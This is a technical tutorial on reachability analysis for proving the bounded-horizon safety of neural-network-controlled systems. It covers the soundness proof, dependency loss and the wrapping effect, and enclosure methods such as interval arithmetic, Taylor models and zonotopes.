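# Reachtube overapproximation for checking the safety of neural-network controllers over a bounded horizon

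## What a reachtube is and how it proves safety

Reachability analysis is a group of methods for computing every state that a system can enter from a given set of starting states. It is mainly used in formal verification, which looks for mathematical proofs that a system meets its requirements. A typical question is whether two aircraft can come too close within the next 20 seconds, whatever their positions and headings when they first detect each other. The analysis computes a set for each moment, large enough to contain every state possible at that moment. Together these sets form a tube, called a reachtube or flowpipe, around all the possible trajectories. If the tube contains no dangerous states, then no trajectory inside it can reach one.

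Reachability analysis has become important for neural-network controllers because the usual certification process does not suit them. Aviation standards require engineers to refine a system's requirements into a complete specification for each component, then check each component against its specification. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, point out that a trained network rarely has such a specification, only a set of example data. They study ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in a version where 45 networks totalling about 3 MB replace lookup tables of over 2 GB. Nobody can write down the correct output of those networks for every input, but it is easy to state that the aircraft must not come within 500 feet of another one. Reachability analysis can check this kind of requirement on the trained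 network combined with a model of the physical system, without needing a specification for the network itself.

### The closed loop

The physical system under control is the plant. Its state x is a list of numbers, for example positions, speeds and angles, and a differential equation

x′ = f(x, u)

gives the rate at which the state changes while the control input is u. The controller is a function u = N(x), where N is a feedforward neural network. Each layer of the network takes the list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and applies an activation function to each entry. The activation function ReLU, max(0, z), leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps every number to a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, has the same shape with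 limits of −1 and 1. A feedforward network has no memory, so the same state always yields the same control value.

Plant and controller together, each feeding the other, make up the closed loop. In practice the network cannot run at every instant, as *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) notes, so most models use sample-and-hold (also known as zero-order hold). The controller samples the state at times 0, δ, 2δ and so on, and the control value stays constant until the next sample:

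x′(t) = f(x(t), N(x(kδ))) for kδ ≤ t < (k+1)δ.

The length δ is the control period. This setup has variants, and a proof applies only to the variant it assumes. Clavière and colleagues apply each command one period after the sample it was computed from, because a real controller needs time to compute. Some tools drop the hold and treat the feedback as continuous.

The rest of the problem consists of an initial set X₀, an unsafe set A and a horizon T, the time up to which the proof should hold. A benchmark from ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition between verification tools, specifies all three. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a car with a neural cruise controller follows another car that suddenly brakes. The state consists of each car's position, speed and acceleration. The gap between the cars starts anywhere from 79 to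 100, and for 5 seconds it must not fall below 10 plus 1.4 times the speed of the following car, a limit of about 52 at the start. The controller runs every 0.1 seconds, so the horizon spans 50 evaluations of the network. The initial set is a box in the state space that contains infinitely many starting points.

### Reachable sets in discrete and continuous time

The definitions are simplest when time moves in steps. A discrete-time plant has the form x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)), where f now returns the next state and not a rate of change. Substituting the controller gives a single closed-loop map, which Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write as

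x(k+1) = f(x(k), N(x(k))) = g(x(k)).

A trajectory is the sequence x(0), x(1), …, x(K) that follows from one starting state x(0). The reachable set R(k) consists of the states x(k) of all trajectories that start in X₀. Equivalently, R(0) = X₀ and R(k+1) = g(R(k)), where g(S) is the set of all g(x) with x in S. The exact reachtube is the sequence R(0), …, R(K). An overapproximation of R(k) is any set E(k) that contains it. The word reachtube also refers to a sequence E(0), …, E(K) of overapproximations.

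Many sets qualify as overapproximations. Of any two, Xiang and Johnson (2018), in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems*, prefer the one with the smaller Hausdorff distance to the exact set. This is the largest distance from a point of either set to the nearest point of the other.

In continuous time, a trajectory is a function x(t) on the interval from 0 to T. The standard theorem for the existence and uniqueness of solutions to differential equations requires f to be Lipschitz continuous in x, which limits how steeply f can change with the state. The control value is constant within each period, so the theorem applies to each period in turn, and the pieces join into one continuous curve. The reachable set R(t) contains the states at time t of all trajectories from X₀, and the reachtube is the union of R(t) over every real t in [0, T]. If the model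 includes disturbances such as wind or sensor error, it bounds them without assigning them probabilities, and R(t) includes the outcome of every disturbance within those bounds.

The phrase "every real number t" matters because a system can be safe at each control update and unsafe in between. For example, a cart with position p and velocity v follows p′ = v and v′ = u. It starts at p = 0 with v = 1, and the controller commands u = −2 for one second, so p(t) = t − t². The cart is at 0 at the start and end of that second, but it reaches 0.25 halfway through. Checking only at the control updates would miss a collision with a wall at p = 0.2.

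The same thing can happen at full scale. In the ACAS Xu model of Clavière and colleagues the two aircraft fly at 700 and 600 feet per second and the controller runs once a second. Head-on, they close by 1,300 feet between two updates, while the circle that counts as a collision is 1,000 feet across. One aircraft could pass right through the circle between two samples. Clavière and colleagues accordingly fault an earlier analysis of ACAS Xu for examining the reachable states at a set of discrete instants only, and call it not totally sound. (A method is sound if it never reports "safe" for an unsafe system.)

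A proof about a discrete-time model covers only the model's time steps, not the time between them. This is a limitation when the model is used in place of a continuous plant. The discrete versions of the ARCH-COMP benchmarks come from forward Euler integration, x(k+1) = x(k) + f(x(k))δ, which only approximates the differential equation.

Computing the exact reachable sets is generally infeasible, so a reachtube uses sets that are somewhat too large. For nonlinear plants, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the reachable states avoid the unsafe ones, with or without a neural network in the loop. The network adds another difficulty because checking even simple input-output properties of a ReLU network is NP-hard, and the worst-case running time of known exact methods grows very rapidly with the size of the network.

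### The proof

Suppose that a procedure called post is sound for one step: for any set S that it receives, it returns a set containing g(S). Choose E(0) so that it contains X₀, and compute E(k+1) = post(E(k)) until step K. Then E(k) contains R(k) at every step, by induction. At step 0 this holds by the choice of E(0). If it holds at step k, then

R(k+1) = g(R(k)) ⊆ g(E(k)) ⊆ post(E(k)) = E(k+1).

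The set g(R(k)) is contained in g(E(k)) because adding inputs to a set can only add outputs, and g(E(k)) is contained in post(E(k)) by the one-step soundness of the procedure.

If every E(k) is disjoint from the unsafe set A, then every trajectory that starts in X₀ is safe at each step k up to K. Its state x(k) lies in R(k), and therefore in E(k), which contains no unsafe state. Xiang and Johnson state this as a lemma with a one-line proof. The lemma does not depend on how well the network was trained, and their demonstration uses a plant and a controller with random coefficients.

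For a continuous plant, the procedure must return two sets per control period. Let φ(τ, x, u) be the state the plant reaches after time τ from x under the constant control u. The first set, E(k+1), must contain φ(δ, x, N(x)) for every x in E(k). The second, B(k), must contain φ(τ, x, N(x)) for every x in E(k) and every τ between 0 and δ. The induction above, with g(x) = φ(δ, x, N(x)), shows that E(k) contains all states possible at time kδ. At any other time t = kδ + τ, with τ < δ, the state lies in B(k), because the trajectory was in E(k) at time kδ and the control has not changed since. If every B(k) is disjoint from A, no trajectory is unsafe at any time up to T. Clavière and colleagues prove soundness along these lines, and *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022) contains a theorem of the same form for an arbitrary time kδ + t′. The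 safety check uses the sets B(k), but the next period starts from the smaller set E(k+1), because starting from B(k) would be sound but more conservative than necessary.

Inside one period the work divides into a network part and a plant part. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, give the loop in a form that many tools share:

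1. Enclose the set of control values that the network can produce on E(k).
2. Combine it with E(k) into a set of pairs (x, u).
3. Propagate the pairs through an extended plant with the equations x′ = f(x, u) and u′ = 0, which keeps each control value constant, and obtain one enclosure for the end of the period and one for the whole of it.
4. Drop the u coordinates and go on to the next period.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) alternates between controller and plant in the same way, also using an extra state whose derivative is zero.

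Disturbances change little. The procedure must then enclose the outcomes of all admissible disturbances during the step, and the induction goes through as before.

Soundness is easy to achieve but does not prove safety by itself. A procedure that returned the whole state space at every step would satisfy the induction but prove nothing, because the whole space includes the unsafe set. The proof needs enclosures that are tight as well as sound, and tightness, unlike soundness, does not carry over from step to step. The next call of the procedure takes all of E(k) as input, including any states the system cannot reach, and then adds excess of its own.

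### When the tube touches the unsafe set

The test can prove that a system is safe, but not that it is unsafe. If E(k) intersects A, the proof fails, but the system may still be safe because the overlap may contain only states that no trajectory visits. Xiang and Johnson's algorithm therefore returns only "safe" or "uncertain".

ARCH-COMP tools report one of three results: verified, falsified or unknown. Falsified means that the tool has found an actual trajectory that violates the specification. Unknown, which other authors call inconclusive, means that it has found neither a proof nor a violation. The tool CORA returned unknown on a spacecraft-docking benchmark in the 2026 edition, where the controller must, for 40 seconds, keep the craft's speed below a limit that depends on its distance from the target. According to Sasaki and colleagues, CORA's simulations looked stable, but the tube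 it computed exploded in size, and the result was unknown after 95 seconds of computation. The benchmark leaves little room for overapproximation, because at the corner of the initial set nearest the target, the highest initial speed is about 0.396 and the limit is about 0.403.

A simulation follows one trajectory from one starting state. A single unsafe trajectory is enough to refute a claim of safety, but any finite number of safe ones leaves infinitely many starting states untested. If one starting state in a thousand leads to a violation, 1,000 independent random simulations have about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of missing every violation. The tutorial *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) describes reachability computation as the exhaustive counterpart of simulation. Reachability computation advances all trajectories by one step, then all of them by the next,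 instead of running each trajectory to its end before starting another. This takes far more computation than a single simulation, but it can replace an infinite number of them.

Simulations are still useful as a check on the software. Xiang and Johnson plotted 1,000 random trajectories of their example, and all lay inside the computed tube. One trajectory clearly outside it would have exposed an error in the program or the theory.

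Falsification also requires care, because integration and rounding errors can make a simulated path touch the unsafe set when the real trajectory does not. CORA therefore simulates random runs first and, if one violates the specification, repeats that run with reachability analysis. JuliaReach, another tool in the competition, picks a single initial point and propagates it with set-based methods. To prove that a trajectory is unsafe, its enclosure must lie entirely inside the unsafe set at some moment, whereas a safety proof requires the reachtube to stay entirely outside it.

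### Avoiding and reaching

Everything so far concerns "avoid" specifications, in which the system must stay out of a set. Controllers usually have a task as well, such as parking a vehicle or bringing a pendulum upright, and a "reach" specification expresses it: every trajectory must enter a goal set G within the horizon. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, define the two for discrete time in a way that amounts to:

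- avoid: for every step k up to K, R(k) has no state in common with A(k);
- reach: for every starting state in X₀ there is a step k up to K at which x(k) lies in G.

The unsafe set may vary with time, so it is written A(k). For example, a pendulum benchmark in ARCH-COMP constrains the angle only from 0.5 to 1 second.

For a reach specification, the right test is containment, not disjointness or overlap. If E(k) ⊆ G for some k, then R(k) ⊆ G, and all trajectories are in the goal at step k. If E(k) only overlaps the goal, the overlapping states may be unreachable. Even if the exact set R(k) overlaps the goal, this shows only that some trajectory gets there.

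Containment of a single E(k) in the goal is sufficient but somewhat stricter than necessary, because it requires all trajectories to be in the goal at the same step, while the definition lets them enter at different steps. A tool can relax this requirement by dividing X₀ into pieces and finding a suitable step for each piece. If the computed tube never touches the goal, either at the steps or between them, then no trajectory reaches the goal before the horizon.

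Containment also appears in "remain" specifications, which require the system to stay inside a set. In one ARCH-COMP benchmark, a cart with a rotating weight must keep all four of its state variables between −2 and 2 for 20 seconds. Staying inside a set is the same as avoiding everything outside it, so the containment must hold at all times, whereas a reach specification requires it at only one time. A navigation benchmark combines avoid and reach specifications by requiring a robot to avoid an obstacle for 6 seconds and be in the goal region at the end. None of these results guarantees anything about the system's behavior after the horizon.

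### A toy loop and dependency loss

A loop with one state variable and two neurons is enough to show how a safe system ends up with an inconclusive result. Let the plant be

x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.5u(k),

which is also what the continuous plant x′ = u does over a control period of half a second. The controller is a network with two ReLU neurons in one hidden layer:

u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Only the term −ReLU(x) is nonzero for positive x, and only ReLU(−x) is nonzero for negative x. In each case the nonzero term equals −x, so the network computes u = −x and the closed loop is x(k+1) = 0.5x(k). The initial set is [−1, 1] and the unsafe set is x ≥ 2. The exact reachable sets are [−1, 1], [−0.5, 0.5], [−0.25, 0.25] and so on, halving at every step. In the continuous version, the state moves straight from x towards 0.5x between updates, so both versions stay out of the unsafe set for all time.

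Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to compute enclosures. It replaces every number by an interval and every operation by one that returns the full range of possible results, treating the operands as if each could take any value in its interval regardless of the others. Starting from x in [−1, 1], the calculation runs as follows:

- ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1], and so does ReLU(−x);
- u lies in −[0, 1] + [0, 1] = [−1, 1];
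- x(1) lies in [−1, 1] + 0.5·[−1, 1] = [−1.5, 1.5].

The same operations on [−1.5, 1.5] give u in [−1.5, 1.5] and x(2) in [−2.25, 2.25]. Each step multiplies the half-width of the interval by 1.5.

| Step | Half-width of exact set | Half-width of computed interval | Does the computed interval meet x ≥ 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | no |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 | yes |
| 3 | 0.125 | 3.375 | yes |
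| 10 | about 0.001 | about 57.7 | yes |

The computed tube proves safety for a horizon of one step. For two steps the result is inconclusive, although the largest state any trajectory can have by then is 0.25. The tube also fails to prove a reach specification with the goal [−0.3, 0.3]. Every trajectory is inside the goal at step 2, but the computed interval [−2.25, 2.25] is much too wide to fit within it.

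The error arises in the sum x + 0.5u, because the calculation treats x and u as independent. It gets the value 1.5 by combining x = 1 with u = 1, but at x = 1 the network outputs −1. The real controller always pushes the state towards zero, while the calculation also allows for a controller that pushes it outwards. A more precise analysis of the network in isolation would not remove the error, because the interval [−1, 1] for u is already the exact range of −x on the initial set.

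This kind of growth is called dependency loss. The tube grows because the analysis treats related quantities, such as state and control, as if they varied independently. Dependency loss can also arise inside the network. The two neurons in the example depend on each other, since ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) are never both positive, but ignoring this happens not to widen the output interval. If both output weights were +1, the network would compute |x|, whose true range is [0, 1], and interval arithmetic would return [0, 2]. Dependency loss is distinct from the wrapping effect, which is the growth that comes from repeatedly enclosing a set in a shape that does not fit it. In the toy loop, every exact reachable set is an interval, so intervals fit exactly and all of the growth is dependency loss.

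To avoid this problem, a tool can track the relation between the state and the control input along with their sets. If a stands for the unknown initial state, then x(0) = a, u(0) = −a and x(1) = 0.5a, and the bound on x(1) is exact. Real controllers rarely reduce to such a simple formula, but a tool can replace the network with a simple function of the state plus a bound on the error. The ACAS Xu controller chooses among only five turn rates, so Clavière and colleagues can use a cruder method, storing each box of states with the one command in force there. Kochdumper and colleagues attribute the tightness of their enclosures to preserving the dependence between the reachable set and the set of control inputs.

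## 1966 to 2017: enclosing the solutions of differential equations

Within one control period the control value is constant, so a tool that verifies a neural-network controller must enclose the motion of the plant under an ordinary differential equation. Mathematicians had worked on this problem for half a century before it arose in verifying neural-network controllers, and current tools still use their methods for the plant. Standard numerical integration returns one approximate trajectory, with an error estimate that is not guaranteed. Validated integration accounts for rounding errors and returns a set that provably contains the exact solution. Nedialkov, Jackson and Corliss point out in *Validated solutions of initial value problems for ordinary differential equations* that a successful run also proves that the solution exists and is unique. The American mathematician Ramon Moore developed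 the first such methods in the 1960s and presented them in his book *Interval Analysis* (1966).

### One step of Moore's method

Moore's method divides the horizon into short time steps. Each step starts with a box X of possible states and computes a box for the states a time h later, in two stages. The first stage finds a rough box B that contains all the solutions throughout the step, and the second uses B to compute a much tighter box for the end of the step. B has to come first because the error of a Taylor expansion depends on the states that the solution passes through during the step. *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov, 2005) describes both stages in detail.

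Every solution of x′ = f(x) satisfies

x(τ) = x(0) + ∫₀^τ f(x(s)) ds.

The right-hand side is the Picard operator, which maps one curve to another. A solution is a curve that it leaves unchanged. To find the rough box, the program guesses a box B and computes X + [0, h]·f(B) in interval arithmetic. If the result lies inside B, the operator maps every curve in B that starts in X to a curve in B. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees a unique solution inside B from each starting state. *Monitoring Temporal Properties using Interval Analysis* (2016) also relies on this argument. If the result does not lie inside B, the program tries a larger box or a shorter step.

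Take the equation x′ = x² with x(0) in [0.9, 1] and a step of h = 0.1:

1. Guess B = [0.9, 1.2]. Then X + [0, 0.1]·B² = [0.9, 1] + [0, 0.144] = [0.9, 1.144]. This lies inside the guess, so all solutions stay in [0.9, 1.144] for the whole step.
2. The second derivative of a solution is 2x³. By Taylor's theorem, x(0.1) = x(0) + 0.1x(0)² + 0.01z³, where z is a state that the solution passes through during the step. The value of z is unknown, but it lies in [0.9, 1.144].
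3. The first two terms add up to a number in [0.981, 1.1], and 0.01z³ lies in [0.0072, 0.0150]. So x(0.1) lies in [0.9882, 1.1150].

The exact solution of this equation is x(0)/(1 − x(0)t), so x(0.1) lies between 0.9890 and 1.1111. One more Taylor term narrows the computed interval to [0.9889, 1.1118]. On a computer, every operation rounds the lower end of an interval down and the upper end up, so the interval still contains the true solution despite rounding. A safety proof in continuous time needs two sets, the rough box and the tight box.

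The rough box limits the step size. In the example, B must have an upper end b with 1 + hb² ≤ b. No such b exists if h exceeds 0.25, although the solution from x(0) = 1 exists until t = 1. Neher and colleagues note that this test usually restricts the step to what the crude Euler method allows, however many Taylor terms the program uses later. Nedialkov, Jackson and Pryce (2001), in *An Effective High-Order Interval Method for Validating Existence and Uniqueness*, proposed a test with higher-order terms to allow longer steps.

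Moore's boxes also never shrink, even when the true set does. For x′ = −x on [−1, 1], a first-order step of 0.1 computes [−1, 1] − 0.1·[−1, 1] = [−1.1, 1.1]. This happens because x(0) appears twice and interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences as independent, which is called dependency loss. Collecting the terms into 0.9·x(0) before evaluating removes the problem. For a linear plant with several state variables, the same rearrangement gives a single matrix T that advances the state by one step.

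### The wrapping effect

In 1965, Moore found a problem that was harder to fix, using the plant x′ = y, y′ = −x. Its trajectories are circles around the origin, and any set of starting states rotates without changing size or shape.

Suppose the initial set is the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] and each step rotates it by 45 degrees. After one step, the true set is the same square standing on a corner, with its corners √2 from the centre. The smallest upright box around it has half-width √2 and twice the area of the square. The next step rotates this box, including the corner regions that no trajectory reaches, and encloses the result in a box of half-width 2. After eight steps, the true set is back where it started, but the computed box is (√2)⁸ = 16 times as wide as the original square.

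Shorter steps widen the enclosure more here, although they usually reduce numerical errors. A turn by an angle θ of up to 90 degrees multiplies the half-width by cos θ + sin θ, and a full revolution takes more turns when each one is smaller.

| Steps per revolution | Turn per step | Growth of the half-width in one revolution |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1 |
| 8 | 45° | 16 |
| 16 | 22.5° | about 72 |
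| 32 | 11.25° | about 178 |
| limit of ever smaller steps | | e^(2π), about 535 |

Quarter turns cause no growth because the turned square fits an upright box exactly. The growth in the other rows involves no dependency loss, since computing each smallest box exactly would give the same numbers.

### Coordinates that turn with the set

An obvious remedy is to let the box turn by storing the set as all points c + Ar, where c is a centre, r ranges over an upright box and A is a matrix whose columns give the directions of the set's edges. This set is a parallelepiped, a box that may be tilted and skewed. When the plant multiplies states by T, the program replaces c by Tc and A by TA and leaves the range of r unchanged. For the rotating square this is exact, apart from the small Taylor and rounding errors of each step.

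The set must still include those errors, and expressing them in the new coordinates requires multiplying them by the inverse of A. This can greatly enlarge them when the edges are nearly parallel. For example, if the edges are (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), a vertical error of 0.001 equals 0.1 times the second edge minus 0.1 times the first, so the program must widen r by a hundred times the error in both coordinates. Edges become nearly parallel whenever the plant stretches one direction more than another. According to Neher and colleagues, the method works well only if all eigenvalues of T have the same magnitude, and they expect it to break down on most problems.

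Rudolf Lohner's QR method keeps the edges perpendicular. After each step it factors TA into a matrix Q with perpendicular columns of length one and a triangular matrix R, and uses Q as the new coordinates. Before factoring, it sorts the columns so that the longest edge of the new rectangle lies along the longest edge of the parallelepiped. Q is easy to invert because its inverse is its transpose, and converting to bad coordinates no longer makes errors grow. Each step still adds some excess, because a rectangle has to enclose a skewed shape. A rectangle is also convex, so even the best one around the crescent-shaped sets that nonlinear plants produce has to include the hollow of the crescent.

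### Taylor models

In *Verified Integration of ODEs and Flows Using Differential Algebraic Methods* (1998), Martin Berz and Kyoko Makino enclose the solutions of differential equations with Taylor models instead of rectangles. A Taylor model consists of a polynomial p in the initial state and an interval I that bounds the error, including discarded high-order terms and rounding.

Neher and colleagues work through the plant u′ = v, v′ = u², with u(0) in [0.95, 1.05] and v(0) in [−1.05, −0.95]. They write the initial state as u(0) = 1 + a and v(0) = −1 + b, with a and b in [−0.05, 0.05], and apply the Picard operator to these expressions symbolically. One application gives

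u = 1 + a + (−1 + b)τ,  v = −1 + b + (1 + a)²τ.

After two more applications, with all terms above third order dropped, setting τ = 0.1 gives

u = 0.904667 + 1.01a + 0.1b + [−0.000051, 0.000079],
v = −0.909333 + 0.19a + 1.01b + 0.1a² + [−0.000176, 0.000161].

The program finds the intervals at the end by guessing and testing, as in Moore's first stage. It widens the polynomials by trial intervals and checks that the Picard operator maps the widened set into itself.

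The range of u is about 0.11 wide, and its error interval is only about a thousandth of that width. Because a and b appear in both formulas, the formulas also capture how u and v vary together, which two separate intervals would lose. The term 0.1a² lets the set curve, so a Taylor model can fit a crescent-shaped set. For linear plants, the reachable set from a box is a parallelepiped, so Taylor models have no obvious advantage over the older interval methods.

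The amount of computation depends mainly on the size of the polynomials. A polynomial of order n in m variables has up to (n + m)!/(n! m!) coefficients. At order 4, the maximum is 15 coefficients for two state variables, 210 for six and 1,820 for twelve. Each state variable needs its own polynomial.

The error interval is the weak point over long horizons. In its simplest form the method passes the interval from step to step much as Moore's method passes its boxes, and wrapping returns on a smaller scale. In the example, the error interval of u more than doubles in width at the second step. Berz and Makino's answer was shrink wrapping, which enlarges the polynomial's coefficients just enough for the polynomial alone to cover the whole set, and then deletes the interval. For instance, Neher and colleagues take the set

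2 + 4a + ½a² + [−0.2, 0.2],  1 + 3b + ab + [−0.1, 0.1],

with a and b in [−1, 1], and multiply every coefficient except the constants by 89/80. Shrink wrapping fails on the same badly skewed sets as the parallelepiped method. Berz and Makino therefore added a second technique, preconditioning, which keeps the coordinates well behaved much as Lohner's method does.

Errors in Taylor model methods can be subtle. Composing two Taylor models is valid only if the outer one holds on the whole range of the inner one. Neher and colleagues break this condition by inserting a model of cos x, whose values reach 1, into a model of eˣ that holds for |x| ≤ ln 2, about 0.69. At x = 0 the result is the interval [2.339, 2.662], which misses the true value e ≈ 2.718. Bünger (2017), in *Shrink wrapping for Taylor models revisited*, gave examples that exposed a flaw in the published shrink-wrapping theorem and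 its proof, and supplied a corrected version. The soundness of a reachtube depends on the theorems behind it, and this flaw went uncorrected for years in a method that people used to produce proofs.

The tool Flow* brought Taylor models into the verification of nonlinear and hybrid systems. Other reachability tools were often compared with it, and some of the first tools for neural-network controllers later used it as their plant solver.

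### Zonotopes

Antoine Girard took a different route, designed for linear plants with disturbances. Girard (2005), in *Reachability of Uncertain Linear Systems Using Zonotopes*, represents reachable sets by zonotopes. A zonotope is a set of the form

Z = { c + β₁g₁ + … + βₚgₚ : −1 ≤ βᵢ ≤ 1 },

where c is the centre and the vectors g₁, …, gₚ are the generators. The square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] has centre (0, 0) and generators (1, 0) and (0, 1). A third generator (1, 1) would turn it into a hexagon. Every zonotope is symmetric about its centre.

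Reachability for linear plants needs two operations, and zonotopes handle both exactly:

- **Linear maps.** Multiplying the set by a matrix M gives the zonotope with centre Mc and generators Mg₁, …, Mgₚ. Eight turns of 45 degrees therefore return the square exactly to its start.
- **Minkowski sums.** The Minkowski sum of two sets, written ⊕, contains every sum of a point from one and a point from the other. For zonotopes, the program adds the centres and joins the two lists of generators.

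Minkowski sums are needed to account for disturbances. If x(k+1) = Ax(k) + v, where the disturbance v can take any value in a set V, then the reachable sets satisfy R(k+1) = AR(k) ⊕ V. For general polytopes, computing this sum repeatedly soon becomes unmanageable. A program that stores vertices has to add every vertex of one set to every vertex of the other, so a square initial set and a four-cornered disturbance set yield 4¹¹, or about 4.2 million, candidate vertices after ten steps. A zonotope for the same problem has 22 generators after ten steps.

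Still, the list of generators grows at every step. The order of a zonotope is the number of generators divided by the dimension, and Kopetzki, Schürmann and Althoff explain in *Methods for Order Reduction of Zonotopes* that the amount of computation most algorithms need depends strongly on it. Tools therefore replace a zonotope of high order with a slightly larger one of lower order. A simple way is to enclose the part of the set formed by the shortest generators in an axis-aligned box. For example, take the generators (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1). The two short ones fit in a box with generators (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2), and merging these with the long ones gives (1.2, 0) and (0, 1.2). The area rises from 5.68 to 5.76, and the order falls from 2 to 1. This reintroduces wrapping, but only for the small part of the set enclosed in the box.

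For linear plants even that is avoidable. Writing out the recursion gives

R(k) = AᵏX₀ ⊕ Aᵏ⁻¹V ⊕ … ⊕ AV ⊕ V,

so R(k+1) needs only AᵏV as a new disturbance term. *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* credits Colas Le Guernic with the resulting algorithm, which updates AᵏX₀ and AᵏV exactly and keeps the accumulated sum of disturbances separately. The program may simplify the set that it reports, but it never multiplies a simplified set by A, so the excess does not feed into later steps. The trick depends on the same matrix applying at every step, which is rarely true of a nonlinear plant.

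Nonlinear plants need one further idea, which is to replace the equation by a linear one and treat the difference as a disturbance. In the equation x′ = x² from before, the exact identity

x² = 2x − 1 + (x − 1)²

holds. All solutions stay in [0.9, 1.144] during the first step, so the last term lies between 0 and 0.0208. Each solution therefore also satisfies x′ = 2x − 1 + w for some disturbance w(t) in [0, 0.0208], and a method for linear plants can take over. The leftover term is quadratic, so halving the distance from the expansion point divides its bound by four. Linearization works best on small sets, and a tool may have to divide a large initial set into pieces.

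*Reachability Analysis of Large Linear Systems with Uncertain Inputs* (2017) distinguishes two ways to build the linear models. A tool can divide the state space into fixed regions with one linear model each, or compute new linear models around the centre of the current set as the analysis proceeds. Fixed regions become impractical in higher dimensions, where a set can extend into exponentially many neighbouring regions.

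CORA, a MATLAB toolbox from Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich, combines zonotopes with linearization around the current set. It also offers polynomial zonotopes, which generalize zonotopes and can have curved boundaries. These became important once control loops included neural networks. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) lists CORA among five tools that competed on seven benchmarks that had nonlinear plants and did not require a neural controller.

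### Why the field settled for bounded horizons

All these methods compute approximations up to a fixed time. In the early 1990s, researchers studying hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switches, had hoped to compute the exact reachable set over unlimited time. A standard example of a hybrid system is a thermostat, where the temperature follows one equation while the heater is on and another while it is off.

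Rajeev Alur and David Dill showed that an algorithm can decide which states are reachable for timed automata, whose continuous variables are clocks that all run at the same speed. *Proving Abstractions of Dynamical Systems Using Numerical Simulations* (Mitra, 2014) dates the turning point to 1995, when Thomas Henzinger showed that the problem is undecidable even for rectangular dynamics, in which the rate of each variable only has to lie within a fixed interval. Such systems can carry out arbitrary computations, because their variables can store a program's counters and their switches can execute its instructions. An algorithm that always decided whether such a system reaches a given state would therefore also decide whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

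An algorithm for unlimited time can still succeed in particular cases. It computes one set after another and stops when a new set adds no states to the earlier ones, but this may never happen. Under x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + 1, the interval [0, 0.5] moves to [1, 1.25], then to [1.5, 1.625], and so on towards 2. Each interval contains new states, so the algorithm runs forever, although the state clearly never exceeds 2. With a bounded horizon, the algorithm stops after a fixed number of steps.

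According to Mitra, by the late 1990s the field had moved to approximate sets over bounded time, represented by polytopes, ellipsoids and later zonotopes. Even over a bounded horizon, some problems remained hard. *A Novel Approach to the Initial Value Problem* (Zhang and Yap, 2025) reports that after more than 40 years of work there was still no complete validated algorithm for differential equations with a box of initial states, meaning one that halts with an answer on every valid input. The paper proposes such an algorithm. Older programs can fail to return an answer. *Monitoring Temporal Properties using Interval Analysis* gives an example with the Lorenz equations, a chaotic system in which tiny differences grow exponentially. The enclosure computed by the validated integrator CAPD in ordinary double precision grew out of control after 25 time units.

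A switch that happens when the state crosses a threshold complicates the computation, because different trajectories in the tube cross the threshold at different times. The tool has to cut the tube along the threshold and start a new computation from each piece, or merge the pieces and accept a looser enclosure. A digital controller with a fixed control period is easier in this respect, because its control value changes at the same known times on every trajectory.

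### Widening a simulation into a tube

A separate line of work starts from ordinary simulations. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois implemented this approach in a tool called C2E2, which covers the initial set with small balls, simulates one trajectory from the centre of each ball, and widens that trajectory into a tube that contains every other trajectory starting in the ball.

How much to widen depends on how fast neighbouring trajectories can drift apart. Let ξ(x, t) be the state at time t of the trajectory that starts at x. A discrepancy function β satisfies

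‖ξ(x₁, t) − ξ(x₂, t)‖ ≤ β(‖x₁ − x₂‖, t)

for all starting states x₁ and x₂, and its value tends to zero as x₁ approaches x₂. If a ball of starting states has centre x₀ and radius δ, then at time t all trajectories from it lie within β(δ, t) of the simulated state ξ(x₀, t).

The procedure then tests each tube against the unsafe set. If the result is inconclusive, it halves the radius, the time step and the simulation error, and tries again. Refinement eventually succeeds for systems that are safe or unsafe by some margin, but it can take a lot of computation, since halving the radius in n dimensions requires roughly 2ⁿ times as many balls. The simulations also need guaranteed error bounds, which again requires validated integration.

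The hard part is finding β. The simplest choice is β(δ, t) = δe^(Lt), where L is a Lipschitz constant of f, but it is usually far too large, and it grows even when trajectories converge. A sharper bound uses the Jacobian J, the matrix of partial derivatives of f. Suppose that the trajectories stay in a convex region S, and that γ is at least as large as every eigenvalue of (J + Jᵀ)/2 anywhere in S. Then

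‖ξ(x₁, t) − ξ(x₂, t)‖ ≤ ‖x₁ − x₂‖ e^(γt).

If γ is negative, the trajectories converge and the tube narrows.

Fan, Kapinski and colleagues (2016) show in *Locally Optimal Reach Set Over-approximation for Nonlinear Systems* that this bound can still be far too loose. They take the oscillator x₁′ = 3x₂, x₂′ = −x₁, whose trajectories are ellipses. The distance between two trajectories never exceeds √3 times its initial value, but γ is 1, so after 10 time units the bound has grown by a factor of about 22,000. The quantity x₁² + 3x₂² stays constant along every trajectory, so if its square root is used as the length of (x₁, x₂), the bound does not grow. As with Lohner's rectangles, the growth came from a shape that did not fit the motion, in this case a circle used for elliptical motion.

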